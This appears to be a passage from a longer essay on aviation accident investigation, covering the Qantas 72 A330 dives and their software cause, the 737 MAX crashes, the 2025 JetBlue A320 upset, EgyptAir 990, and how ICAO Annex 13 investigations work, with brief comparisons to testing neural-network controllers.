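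Two minutes after the first false value, the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and lost 690 feet. It lost another 400 feet in a second, gentler dive less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone, and the first dive threw almost everyone not wearing one against the ceiling.

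The crew followed the instructions on the aircraft's screens, but none of those instructions could have prevented the dives. Switching off the faulty unit's air data would have prevented them, but the instruction to do that did not appear until long after the second dive.

### What the recorders kept

The flight data recorder showed that the elevators had moved far enough to account for the dives, that neither pilot had pushed a sidestick forward, that the autopilot was off, and that there was no turbulence in the acceleration readings. That left the three primary flight control computers as the possible cause, because they automatically lower the nose if the angle of attack is so high that the wings may stall. Just before each dive, the recorder had stored an angle of attack of 50.6° from the faulty unit, when the true angle was about 2°.

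The recorder did not store the computers' pitch commands, and it stored only a small part of the data the computers received. The faulty unit sent the angle of attack 16 times a second, and the recorder kept one of those values each second. A spike (a brief false reading) that lasted for a single value therefore had a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of being recorded. A spike that lasted for six values, nearly 0.4 seconds, had a 6 in 16 chance, or about 38%, and only a spike that lasted a full second was certain to be recorded.

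The number of recorded spikes gives a rough idea of how many are missing. The ATSB puts it at 42 in its text, but its breakdown by size adds up to 55. Based on 42, the unit sent about 110 spikes if each lasted for six values, and about 670 if each lasted for one. Using 55 would raise both estimates by almost a third.

Readings taken once a second also hide the interval between spikes. If two spikes begin 1.2 seconds apart, the recorder can capture both only if the first lasts more than 0.2 seconds. It would miss at least one of them if each lasted for a single value. Lack of storage did not prevent more frequent recording. At the recorder's 12 bits per value, all 16 readings a second from all three units would fill about 6.5 megabytes in 25 hours, and the aircraft's quick access recorder had a 230-megabyte disk.

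The quick access recorder also sampled the angle once a second, at different moments, and stored 46 spikes. It could not represent angles above 45° and subtracted about 45° from them, so it stored a spike of 50.6° as 5.8°, which could pass for a normal reading.

The flight data recorder could hide a fault because, when an air data unit marked a measurement as invalid, the recorder took that measurement from another unit instead. As a result, it stored only two spikes in the faulty unit's inertial data, such as pitch and heading, while the quick access recorder, which mostly stayed with the faulty unit, stored many. The substitution helps investigators work out how the aircraft flew, but not what a particular computer received. Angle of attack was an exception, since the flight data recorder always stored the readings from units 1 and 2 separately.

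### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

With three readings of the same quantity, engineers commonly use the middle one, so that a single bad sensor has little effect. The A330's computers did this for most measurements. For the angle of attack, however, sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the two sensors on the right could both be wrong and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, limited how fast that average could change, and added three rules:

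1. If any reading differs from the middle one by more than a set threshold for more than one second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. If reading 1 or 2 differs from the middle one by more than a threshold, stop using the current readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the average of the current readings 1 and 2 once, without a comparison or a limit on its change. Then return to normal.

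A lasting fault cannot get past these rules, because the first rule removes the faulty unit before the hold ends. A single short spike is over by the time the computers take a new reading. The weakness appears when a spike shorter than one second starts a hold and another spike is present at the moment the hold ends. The first dive probably began like this:

| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used by the computers |
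|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, accepted without a check |
| 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on the rate of change normally weakens the effect of a false reading, but here it prolonged the effect, because the value could return to 2.3° only gradually after the second spike ended. For about 1.8 seconds it stayed high enough to trigger two automatic protections, and the captain's sidestick had no effect. One protection could move the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°, which together account for the recorded elevator position of about 10°.

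Airbus introduced the flaw while trying to fix a different one. It had first used the A320's rules, which had no hold. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, a sister aircraft with the same flight control design, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected the correct reading from sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the rules and added the hold. It judged that the aircraft could rely on an old value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so it made the computers take a new reading before starting another hold.

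In its safety assessment, Airbus considered a dive that the crew could not counteract. It identified only one way false readings could cause such a dive, the simultaneous failure of two air data units, and put the probability below one in a billion flight hours. Airbus had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the new rules could handle them.

### Reconstructing the missing commands

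Airbus had written the flight control rules in a formal graphical language, in which every symbol had one defined meaning. Engineers could turn the rules into simulation code automatically. They used the simulator from the aircraft's development to work out what the computers had commanded.

Investigators first entered the recorded elevator positions into a simulation. The simulated aircraft pitched down as the real one had, which confirmed that turbulence had not contributed. Next they entered the pilots' recorded sidestick movements, which did not produce the recorded elevator positions. Finally they entered two false angle-of-attack spikes and varied how long the second one continued after the hold ended. When it continued for about 0.4 seconds, the simulated elevators moved as the real ones had.

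This match is moderate evidence by itself, because the engineers adjusted the duration until the result fitted. Reproducing the second dive required more adjustment. The engineers needed at least four spikes and two holds, and one spike had to be 16.9°, a size that the recorder captured only later in the flight. A different pattern might fit the second dive equally well.

The aircraft's fault messages provide a separate check. Each flight control computer has two channels with unsynchronised clocks, so the channels read the spikes at slightly different times and briefly calculated different elevator positions. According to the written design, that mismatch should make computer 1 give up control of the elevators and computer 3 report a fault soon afterwards. The aircraft logged both faults at the time of the first dive.

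Two incompatible explanations matched the recorded headings of the Eastwind 737, but on Qantas 72 the software's written rules excluded most of the possible explanations. The engineers could run these rules in a simulator, but they had to choose which false readings to try because the recorder had kept so few of the real ones. By reading the design, they could find the one moment when a bad value from a single unit could get through.

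Engineers could also run a neural network in a simulator, but they could not read its weights to find out which inputs to try. They would have to search through many patterns of false readings for one that produced a dive. If they found one, they would not know how many others there were.

Airbus also used the written design to identify which other aircraft had the problem. The A320 and A380 were not at risk, because their rules for the angle of attack did not include a hold. A review of the A330's rules for other measurements found only minor weaknesses, limited to flights on which one air data unit was already out of use. Airbus then redesigned the angle-of-attack rules.

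### The fault that investigators could not trace

Investigators learned less about the air data unit, although they had it undamaged. They did deduce that the most common spike was an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit sends each value as a string of 32 binary digits, some of which form a label (such as "altitude") and others the value. The digits for 37,000 feet include a 1 in the place worth 32,768 feet and another in the place worth 4,096 feet. In an angle of attack, the same two places are worth 45° and 5.625°, which add up to 50.625°, the size of the most common spike. The remaining 136 feet fall in places that the recorder did not keep for angle of attack.

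The unit had apparently sent the aircraft's altitude under the label for angle of attack. The ATSB calls this link only possible, because some later angle-of-attack spikes did not match the altitude. The evidence is stronger for Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, where 88% of the spikes exactly matched the altitude at the time, even while the aircraft was descending. Investigators could make these comparisons because an industry standard defines what each digit means for each parameter, whereas no standard does this for a neural network's activations.

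The unit should have stored fault messages and hourly temperatures in its own memory, but it stored no fault messages from the flight and no temperatures after the trouble began. Switching the unit off and on cleared the fault, and tests with heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference did not bring it back. The manufacturer listed 24 ways the unit could have mixed up its data and found only one plausible. Even that one could not explain the errors in the inertial data or a series of false messages about the heating of the air sensors.

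The same unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, and another with a similar serial number did so in December 2008. About 8,000 units of this model were in service, so two failures in one of them suggest a hardware weakness. The ATSB could not determine how many other units had this weakness, because the manufacturer had not recorded the batch numbers of the components. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have triggered the fault by striking a chip, but the investigators had too little evidence to tell and no practical way to test the units for it.

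The investigation of the flight control computers went better than that of the air data unit because the computers had followed their design, so engineers could use it to work out the commands that nobody had recorded. The air data unit had departed from its design, so the design could not make up for the lost memory, since readable code can replace missing data only when the hardware runs the code correctly.

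### Lessons for new systems

The ATSB ended its analysis with seven lessons for manufacturers, none of which was to record more flight parameters. Two were that designers should expect sensors to produce patterns of false data that nobody has seen before, and should not assume that lists of known equipment failures are complete. Another was that equipment makers should check data after each important stage of processing. The faulty unit had checked that its values were within range, but only before the stage at which it mixed them up.

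The ATSB also asked designers to protect chips against high-energy particles, and manufacturers to record the batch numbers of important components. Records of a unit's performance should include every reported problem, not just those that lead mechanics to remove it. The ATSB thought a fuller record would not have prevented this accident, because the unit's history was not unusual enough to justify an investigation.

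The most relevant lesson for learned controllers is to test a system with different inputs in every mode, and especially during changes between modes. An engineer can list the few modes in the A330's angle-of-attack rules, and the flaw was in the change from the hold back to normal operation. In a network like the toy example, each of the three activations is either zero or above zero, so there are at most eight combinations to test. A network with 768 such activations has up to 2<sup>768</sup>. Many of these can never occur, but nobody could test the rest one by one.

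The accident proved that the flaw could cause a dive. The ATSB also considered whether the flaw had made the A330 less safe than the rules allowed. A330s and A340s had flown 28 million hours with one such dive, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 for an event of this severity. But with only one event, the estimate is imprecise. If such dives occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million hours. Because this range extends above 10, the flight record does not establish that such dives were rare enough.

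The ATSB published its first findings on 14 November 2008, five weeks after the accident, and its final report in December 2011. Eight days after the accident, Airbus had already told A330 operators that crews should switch off an air data unit if a particular fault message appeared. On 27 December 2008 another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Its crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

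### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later. The first response to the crash was again a procedure for pilots, but this time it did not prevent another accident.

The data showed that the left angle-of-attack sensor had been reading about 20° higher than the right one. They also showed repeated automatic nose-down commands to the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch trim. The pilots trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control. The recorder stored automatic trim commands separately from the pilots' own, so investigators did not have to infer which had moved the stabiliser.

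The commands came from a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a high reading while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS could trim the nose down for about nine seconds. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the reading was still high. Commands that last seconds are easy to see in data sampled once a second, unlike the spikes on Qantas 72.

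The recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, when the same sensor error had set off MCAS. That crew had turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches and completed the flight. Indonesian investigators concluded in their final report of October 2019 that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, which mechanics had fitted just before that earlier flight.

Much of this was public within a month. On 6 November 2018 Boeing warned airlines that false angle-of-attack readings could cause repeated nose-down trim. The next day the FAA told crews in an emergency directive to use the cut-out switches. Neither document named MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals, but Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. The Indonesian preliminary report of 28 November included graphs of the recorded trim commands.

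On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX 8, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the left sensor's reading had jumped to 74.5° while the right sensor's was about 15°. MCAS trimmed the nose down twice. The recorder then stored a third automatic command but no movement of the stabiliser, as would be expected if the crew had used the cut-out switches. Investigators could infer this because they had data on both the command and its result, whereas on Qantas 72 they had only the result.

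By that time the aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still near take-off power, and the pilots could not trim it with the hand wheel. They appear from the data to have turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other countries. Ethiopia's investigators published the main recorder data on 4 April. American and French investigators later disputed parts of the Ethiopian final report.

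Boeing and the FAA understood the basic mechanism of the first crash within about ten days, so a lack of data does not explain the second. They relied on pilots to follow the procedure while Boeing changed the software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly because it believed the directive would control the risk until the new software was ready.

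The Airbus procedure was easier to carry out because the crew received a specific message that a unit had failed and could switch it off before the aircraft dived. A MAX crew had to recognise the problem from its effects, amid stall warnings and conflicting instrument readings, while the software was already pushing the nose down.

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, does not act if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Engineers could change particular rules and test each change. Retraining a neural network to remove a fault may also change what it does in situations where it had worked well.

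### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB narrative republished on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

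The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's accident investigation bureau, says that the autopilot was on and corrected the nose-down movement after four to five seconds. The movement probably happened while control was passing from one elevator and aileron computer to another. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), an airline service report attributed the movement to the second computer, which mechanics replaced.

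Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus alerted airlines, and European and American regulators made its instructions mandatory the same day. Airlines had to replace the affected version of the computer, L104, with L103+, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. For most aircraft this meant going back to earlier software. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and within days fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

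Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers. However, *A320 groundings there was no solar flare*, an analysis in the newsletter Visual Approach, found that solar radiation had been unusually low on the day of the incident and in the week before it. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. Their lawyers point out that the French notice does not mention radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

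The solar data are good evidence against a radiation storm, but they do not rule out a particle strike. As the ATSB noted after Qantas 72, high-energy particles are always present at cruising altitude, and their intensity was not unusual during any of the three failures it studied. The French account does not rule out a particle strike either, because one could have caused the change of computers that may explain how the nose dropped.

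The NTSB released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and its investigation was still open in August. Airbus could withdraw the suspect software without knowing the trigger, much as it had rewritten the A330's rules while the air data unit's fault remained unexplained. A few years without a similar A320 upset will be weak evidence that Airbus found the right cause, because the A330's flaw was in service for about 15 years before two spikes 1.2 seconds apart triggered it.

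## How independent investigation works, and where it has failed

Australian investigators found the flaw in the A330 using Airbus's design documents and simulator. Companies rarely help outsiders document their mistakes, but Airbus had less to lose because the ATSB could not punish it or decide who should compensate the passengers. ICAO wrote Annex 13 to create similar conditions everywhere. Its rules on independence, protection and participation do not depend on what a recorder measures, so they could also apply to failures of learned systems. But many states do not follow them, and states in the same investigation sometimes disagree about what the recorders show.

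### What the rules guard against

Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out blame. Desjardin (2020), an ICAO safety officer, quotes the wording in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." A mechanic who could go to prison over a loose bolt has good reason to keep quiet about it, but investigators need to hear about the bolt quickly so that other airlines can check theirs. The rule also makes investigators look beyond individual fault. A court can stop once it has established who broke a duty, but a safety investigator who learns that a pilot moved the wrong levers, as in the Yeti crash, still has to ask why pilots confuse them.

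Independence from the regulator matters because the regulator certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and approves routes, so its decisions are often among the causes of an accident. In January 2026, the NTSB attributed the Washington collision to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airliners. An investigator employed by the FAA would have found it hard to blame their employer.

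South Korea had a weaker arrangement when the Jeju Air 737 crashed at Muan. *Is there an Annex 13 problem with the NTSB?*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, points out that the country's investigators reported to the transport ministry. The same ministry oversees airports, including the concrete structure that the aircraft hit. Even an honest report from such a body invites suspicion, which is why ICAO teaches that investigators must be impartial and appear so. The rule covers not only regulators but anyone else who could interfere. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, lists the media, victims' representatives, manufacturers, airlines and the threat of blame proceedings as sources of pressure.

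The state must also protect the wreckage and give investigators access to it. Police may want the same evidence, and a prosecutor who locks the recorders in a safe can stop a safety investigation without meaning to.

Rule 5.12 protects records such as cockpit voice and image recordings, witness statements, medical information and the investigators' own opinions from uses outside the investigation. According to ICAO, the sole purpose of this protection is to keep safety information available. Pilots work beside a live microphone, and they will accept it more readily if they trust that nobody will use the recordings against them.

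Each state designates an authority that can allow a protected record to be disclosed if it decides that the value of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and to future ones, at home and abroad. If a prosecutor wants the voice recording to prove that a captain ignored a warning, the authority must weigh its value as evidence against the chance that pilots will speak less freely, or cut the recorder's power after an incident.

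The test probably favours disclosure more than ICAO intended, because a prosecutor can show exactly what a recording would prove, but nobody can identify which pilots, in which countries, will stay silent because it was disclosed. The 2006 wording, in ICAO's *Text of Amendment 11 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices*, left the decision to the state's judicial authorities. ICAO set up an expert group in 2014 to finish revising the rule, and a state can now designate another body to make the decision.

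Accredited representatives guard against an investigating state overlooking or hiding the faults of its own airline or air traffic controllers. They may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the recorder readout, and join discussions of the causes. In return, they may not disclose what they learn without the investigating state's consent.

The deadlines and the duty to publish make it harder to suppress a report. If the leading state issues neither a final report nor an interim statement in reasonable time, another participating state may ask for its consent to publish the safety issues. According to IATA, that state should publish if it gets no reply within 30 days. The leading state can therefore still block publication by refusing within that time.

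### Manufacturers in the investigation

Independent investigators may not know how a particular hydraulic valve works. The NTSB deals with this through its party system, in which companies and agencies with relevant expertise supply specialists to working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. When EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, crashed in 1999, the parties were the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney.

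One group took apart pieces of that aircraft's elevator system, a possible cause of the crash. The NTSB's *Systems Group Chairman’s Factual Report Addendum* (2000) lists seven members. Four were from Boeing, which had designed the parts being examined, and the others were the group's chairman from the NTSB, one person from EgyptAir and one consultant to the Egyptian authorities.

The NTSB has good reasons to include interested parties in its investigations. Nobody outside Boeing knew the 767's elevators as well as Boeing's engineers did, and the NTSB could not afford to employ a specialist in every system of every aircraft. A manufacturer whose engineers take part also learns of a defect on the day the group finds it, and can warn airlines before any report appears. Parties with opposing interests can also check each other's work, as EgyptAir's engineer could check Boeing's.

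Companies sometimes find evidence against themselves. During the EgyptAir investigation, Boeing was looking for failed bellcranks, the pivoting levers that pass movement to the elevator's actuators. The aviation journalists Lopez and Norris reported that Boeing's laboratory tests showed a broken bellcrank could stay rigidly in place, so mechanics following the inspection procedure would miss it.

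The main objection is that the companies likely to be at fault help decide which questions the group asks. Their engineers suggest tests, supply design data and run the simulations, and an investigator may not notice what they leave out. After the Eastwind incident, the NTSB could challenge Boeing's simulation because it had built its own. When only the manufacturer can run the model, investigators have to trust the manufacturer's results or work without them.

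The NTSB limits the risk by keeping lawyers and insurers out of the groups. The parties help collect facts and may submit their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on the probable cause. The NTSB can also discipline a party. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters details of the Alaska Airlines investigation, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information produced by the investigation but let it remain a party.

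American law also bars anyone from using the Board's reports in a civil suit for damages. Without this rule, a finding of probable cause could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to one side, and every party would treat the investigation as the first stage of the trial. Courts do admit the investigators' factual reports, however, so a company can still gain from influencing which facts a group records.

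On balance, the system is a defensible way to gather facts, provided investigators can check the most important ones themselves. This gets harder as designs become more complicated.

### How many states follow the rules

ICAO audits its member states with a standard list of questions and marks each answer satisfactory or not. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives these results for accident investigation.

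| Requirement | States that meet it |
|---|---|
| Independent investigation authority | 44% |
| Separation from judicial inquiries | 41% |
| Legal protection for investigation records, such as voice recordings | Less than 50% |
| Effective process for investigating serious incidents | 38% |
| Procedures for publishing the final report within 12 months | Less than 49% |
| Comprehensive training programme for investigators | Less than 25% |

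In audits reported in 2016, ICAO found about 54% of states unsatisfactory on the legal independence of accident investigation, and the current figure is 56%. The two figures may not come from identical questions, and ICAO describes the latest result as a slight improvement on the previous three years, but there is no sign of much progress in a decade.

Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight areas that ICAO audits. In 2024, states gave satisfactory answers to 56.1% of the questions on investigation, compared with 82.5% for airworthiness. The investigation score had risen 2.6 percentage points since 2014, the smallest gain of the eight areas. In North and Central America and the Caribbean, it fell from 64% to 55%.

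These scores measure laws, staff and procedures, not the quality of investigations. They also count every state equally, so a country with a few flights a day affects the average as much as the United States does. A small state can delegate an investigation to a neighbour or a regional body and get a good report, although it still needs a small authority of its own to open the case. Independent investigators therefore probably cover well over 44% of the world's flights.

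Safety investigations that are not separate from the courts can be delayed. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason that final reports come late or never appear. In some countries, these proceedings take priority over the safety investigation, which may then have to stop or wait for evidence.

### EgyptAir 990

EgyptAir 990 left New York for Cairo on 31 October 1999 and crashed into the Atlantic south of Nantucket half an hour later, killing all 217 people on board. The crash was in international waters, so Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, was responsible for investigating it. Egypt delegated the investigation to the NTSB within a day.

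Both recorders survived. The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP, 60 Miles South of Nantucket, Massachusetts* (2002) gives the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:48:18 | Sound like the cockpit door, as the captain leaves for the toilet |
| 1:48:30 | Three unclear syllables |
| 1:48:40 | The relief first officer says quietly, "I rely on God" |
| 1:49:45 | The autopilot disconnects |
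| 1:49:53 | The throttles move to idle; a second later the elevators push the nose down |
| 1:50:06 | The captain returns, asking what is happening |
| 1:50:21 | The left elevator keeps moving nose-up and the right one reverses to nose-down; the engines' fuel switches start moving to cut-off |
| 1:50:31 | The captain begins repeating, "Pull with me" |
| 1:50:38 | The second recorder stops, for lack of electrical power |

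The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer had put the aircraft into the dive, but it did not determine why. He had said "I rely on God" eleven times. The autopilot disconnected without a warning tone, which meant someone had disconnected it by hand. The NTSB believed the elevators moved in opposite directions because the captain was pulling on his control column while the relief first officer pushed on his.

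The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* rejects this and points to a mechanical defect. The wreckage contained sheared rivets in two bellcranks of the right elevator and a sheared pin in one of its hydraulic actuators. Egypt argued that the right elevator could have moved without a pilot's command if two actuators had failed. The report calls this plausible but not proven. It also suggests that the relief first officer may have dived to avoid another object, and objects that the United States would not release radar data needed to test the idea.

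The voice recording was as open to dispute as the flight data. Four members of the group that transcribed it thought three unclear syllables sounded like "control it", one heard something like "hydraulic", and five could make out no words. Translators first translated the relief first officer's phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God". They changed the translation after Egyptian officials explained that people commonly say the phrase before everyday tasks.

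The sheared parts alone are weak evidence, because an aircraft that hits the sea at high speed will have many broken rivets. In 2000, mechanics found two failed bellcranks on an Aeromexico 767, which, together with Boeing's laboratory result, makes it more believable that one had failed before the dive. But an elevator fault cannot move the throttles to idle or the fuel switches to cut-off. The mechanical account must also explain why a person made each of those movements, while in the NTSB's account at least the throttles need no separate explanation. The recorded sequence therefore favours the NTSB's account, though it gives no evidence of motive.

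Egypt had a better case about procedure. It had expected a partnership of equals, but its delegation often learned the NTSB's views from the press first, and says the NTSB often ignored its input. Learmount reports in *Pilot suicide or mechanical failure?* that Egypt proposed 18 kinds of elevator failure, but the NTSB considered only four worth investigating and ran only those in a simulator. Egypt also argued that many of the tests went beyond what the simulator could represent. A state that delegates an investigation keeps the right to take part, but the state that accepts it decides which tests to run.

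Both sides had interests at stake. EgyptAir belonged to the Egyptian state, and Egypt's report came from its aviation regulator, which could not serve as the investigating authority under today's independence rule. The NTSB relied on Boeing's engineers. Publication was the best safeguard, because the NTSB attached Egypt's response to its own report and anyone can compare the two.

Every number in the dispute had a fixed meaning and a known accuracy. The two states agreed on the aircraft's path and the recorded positions of its elevators, but disagreed about what had moved the elevators. A record of the force on each pilot's control column would probably have settled that question, as it would have for the Eastwind 737.

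### Ethiopian 302

The dispute over the second 737 MAX crash was narrower. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the accident. The report gave the most probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS, as quoted by Flightradar24. The American and French investigators did not dispute Boeing's role, but they considered the crew's actions a critical contributing factor as well, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

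Each side could cite the flight data, which show both the MCAS commands and the high engine power. Whether to call the crew's failure to reduce power a cause depends on how much one can expect of pilots facing several contradictory warnings, and flight recorders do not measure that.

The states also disagreed about why the left angle-of-attack sensor had failed. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault that dated from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and said Ethiopia had supplied no evidence for an electrical fault. The flight recorder stored the sensor's output but could not store the state of the vane.

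As with EgyptAir, each state's account favored its own side. Ethiopia held the American manufacturer responsible, while the NTSB held both the manufacturer and the crew of a state-owned Ethiopian airline responsible. The French opinion deserves extra weight because France's investigators had read out the recorders and had less reason to protect either Boeing or Ethiopian Airlines.

Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of its final report instead of appending them as Annex 13 recommends. The NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing them on its own website. The NTSB had no other remedy because ICAO cannot fine a state or rewrite its report. A small country with a little-known investigator would have found it harder to draw attention to its objections.

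Such public disputes are uncommon. AviationPros calls this one a "rare fracture" among authorities in the same investigation. These two cases show how well the rules work when states disagree, but they don't show how often that happens.

### When the state itself may be responsible

An investigator's independence from the aviation regulator offers little protection when the country's own military has shot the aircraft down. On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defence forces fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and had not closed its airspace. It blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting that its forces had shot the aircraft down.

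Under Annex 13, Iran led the investigation. Its investigators worked inside the civil aviation regulator and had to question the armed forces. The recorders were not read until July, in Paris. The final report, in March 2021, said the missile unit had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target after someone misaligned its equipment. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, objected that the report described what had happened without explaining why the system had allowed it. Investigators could not have learned why from the recorders, because the important evidence was in military files that Iran controlled.

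In 2022, Canada presented a paper on such conflicts of interest to the ICAO assembly, together with the European Union's members and other states. The paper mentions no particular accident, but argues that a state involved in downing an aircraft has an incentive to delay the inquiry, mishandle evidence or override its investigators' independence. Even if the state does none of this, other countries may distrust its recommendations and ignore them.

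ICAO's council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, partly in response to these concerns. After some recent accidents with suspected links to attacks, states had stopped the safety investigation or transferred it entirely to another organisation, and the final report came late or not at all. The amendment makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay, since some authorities had read the old wording as permitting restrictions. According to ICAO, new guidance also says that states with a real or apparent conflict of interest may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body, invite ICAO or other states to observe it, and publish verified facts promptly.

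Delegating an investigation to another country has worked before. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, the home of most of the victims. The Dutch report appeared 15 months later and criticised Ukraine for leaving its airspace open, a criticism a Ukrainian investigator might not have made. A separate criminal inquiry dealt with who had fired the missile.

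Ukraine, however, wanted an outside investigator. Under the new guidance, the state with the conflict of interest still decides, and it may use any of the options or none. Another state can ask to take over if the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, but a state that opens a poor investigation keeps control of it. Amendment 20 becomes applicable only on 23 November 2028, and even then a government can notify ICAO that its national rules differ. It will probably help governments that want others to believe their findings, but it would have done little to make Iran open its military files.

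### Recommendations that bind nobody

An investigation prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. Annex 13 requires a state that receives a safety recommendation to reply within 90 days and explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing. American law also gives the FAA 90 days to respond to a recommendation from the NTSB, but neither rule requires anyone to carry out the recommendation.

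The NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA after the Washington collision, which killed 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that in September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable. The NTSB uses that rating when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that the NTSB considers inadequate, or takes too long. Because the NTSB is grading replies to its own advice, a response it rates unacceptable may sometimes be reasonable. The FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

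The most serious disagreement is about ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilots. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, says it could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The NTSB had recommended it after earlier accidents, and the FAA has still not said whether it will write a rule requiring the equipment.

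Similar delays affected the 737's rudder measurements. Giving investigators the power to issue orders could slow them down, because an agency that gives orders has to consult the people affected, estimate costs and defend its decisions in court. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within days of the Roselawn crash partly because it had to do none of this. The NTSB would also lose some independence if it could give orders, since it would sooner or later have to investigate an accident involving equipment or procedures it had imposed.

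In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote safety rules and investigated accidents until 1958. In 1974 Congress made the NTSB fully independent, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise any other agency. The accident record cannot show which arrangement was safer, because too much else in aviation changed over those years.

Protection from blame and damages probably matters more to companies' cooperation than investigators' lack of power to compel changes, which defenders of the present system also credit. The FAA takes part in the investigations and can turn a finding into a mandatory order within weeks, so a company that reveals a defect already risks an expensive fix. The argument for withholding that power from investigators is stronger between states, because few governments would let a foreign investigator issue orders to their regulator or their manufacturers.

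An investigator who cannot order changes can still be effective if someone else has both the power and a reason to act, but one who cannot obtain evidence is weak. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and companies still cooperate with it. Iran's investigators had no comparable power to compel evidence from the army, and it is hard to see what anyone gained from that limit.

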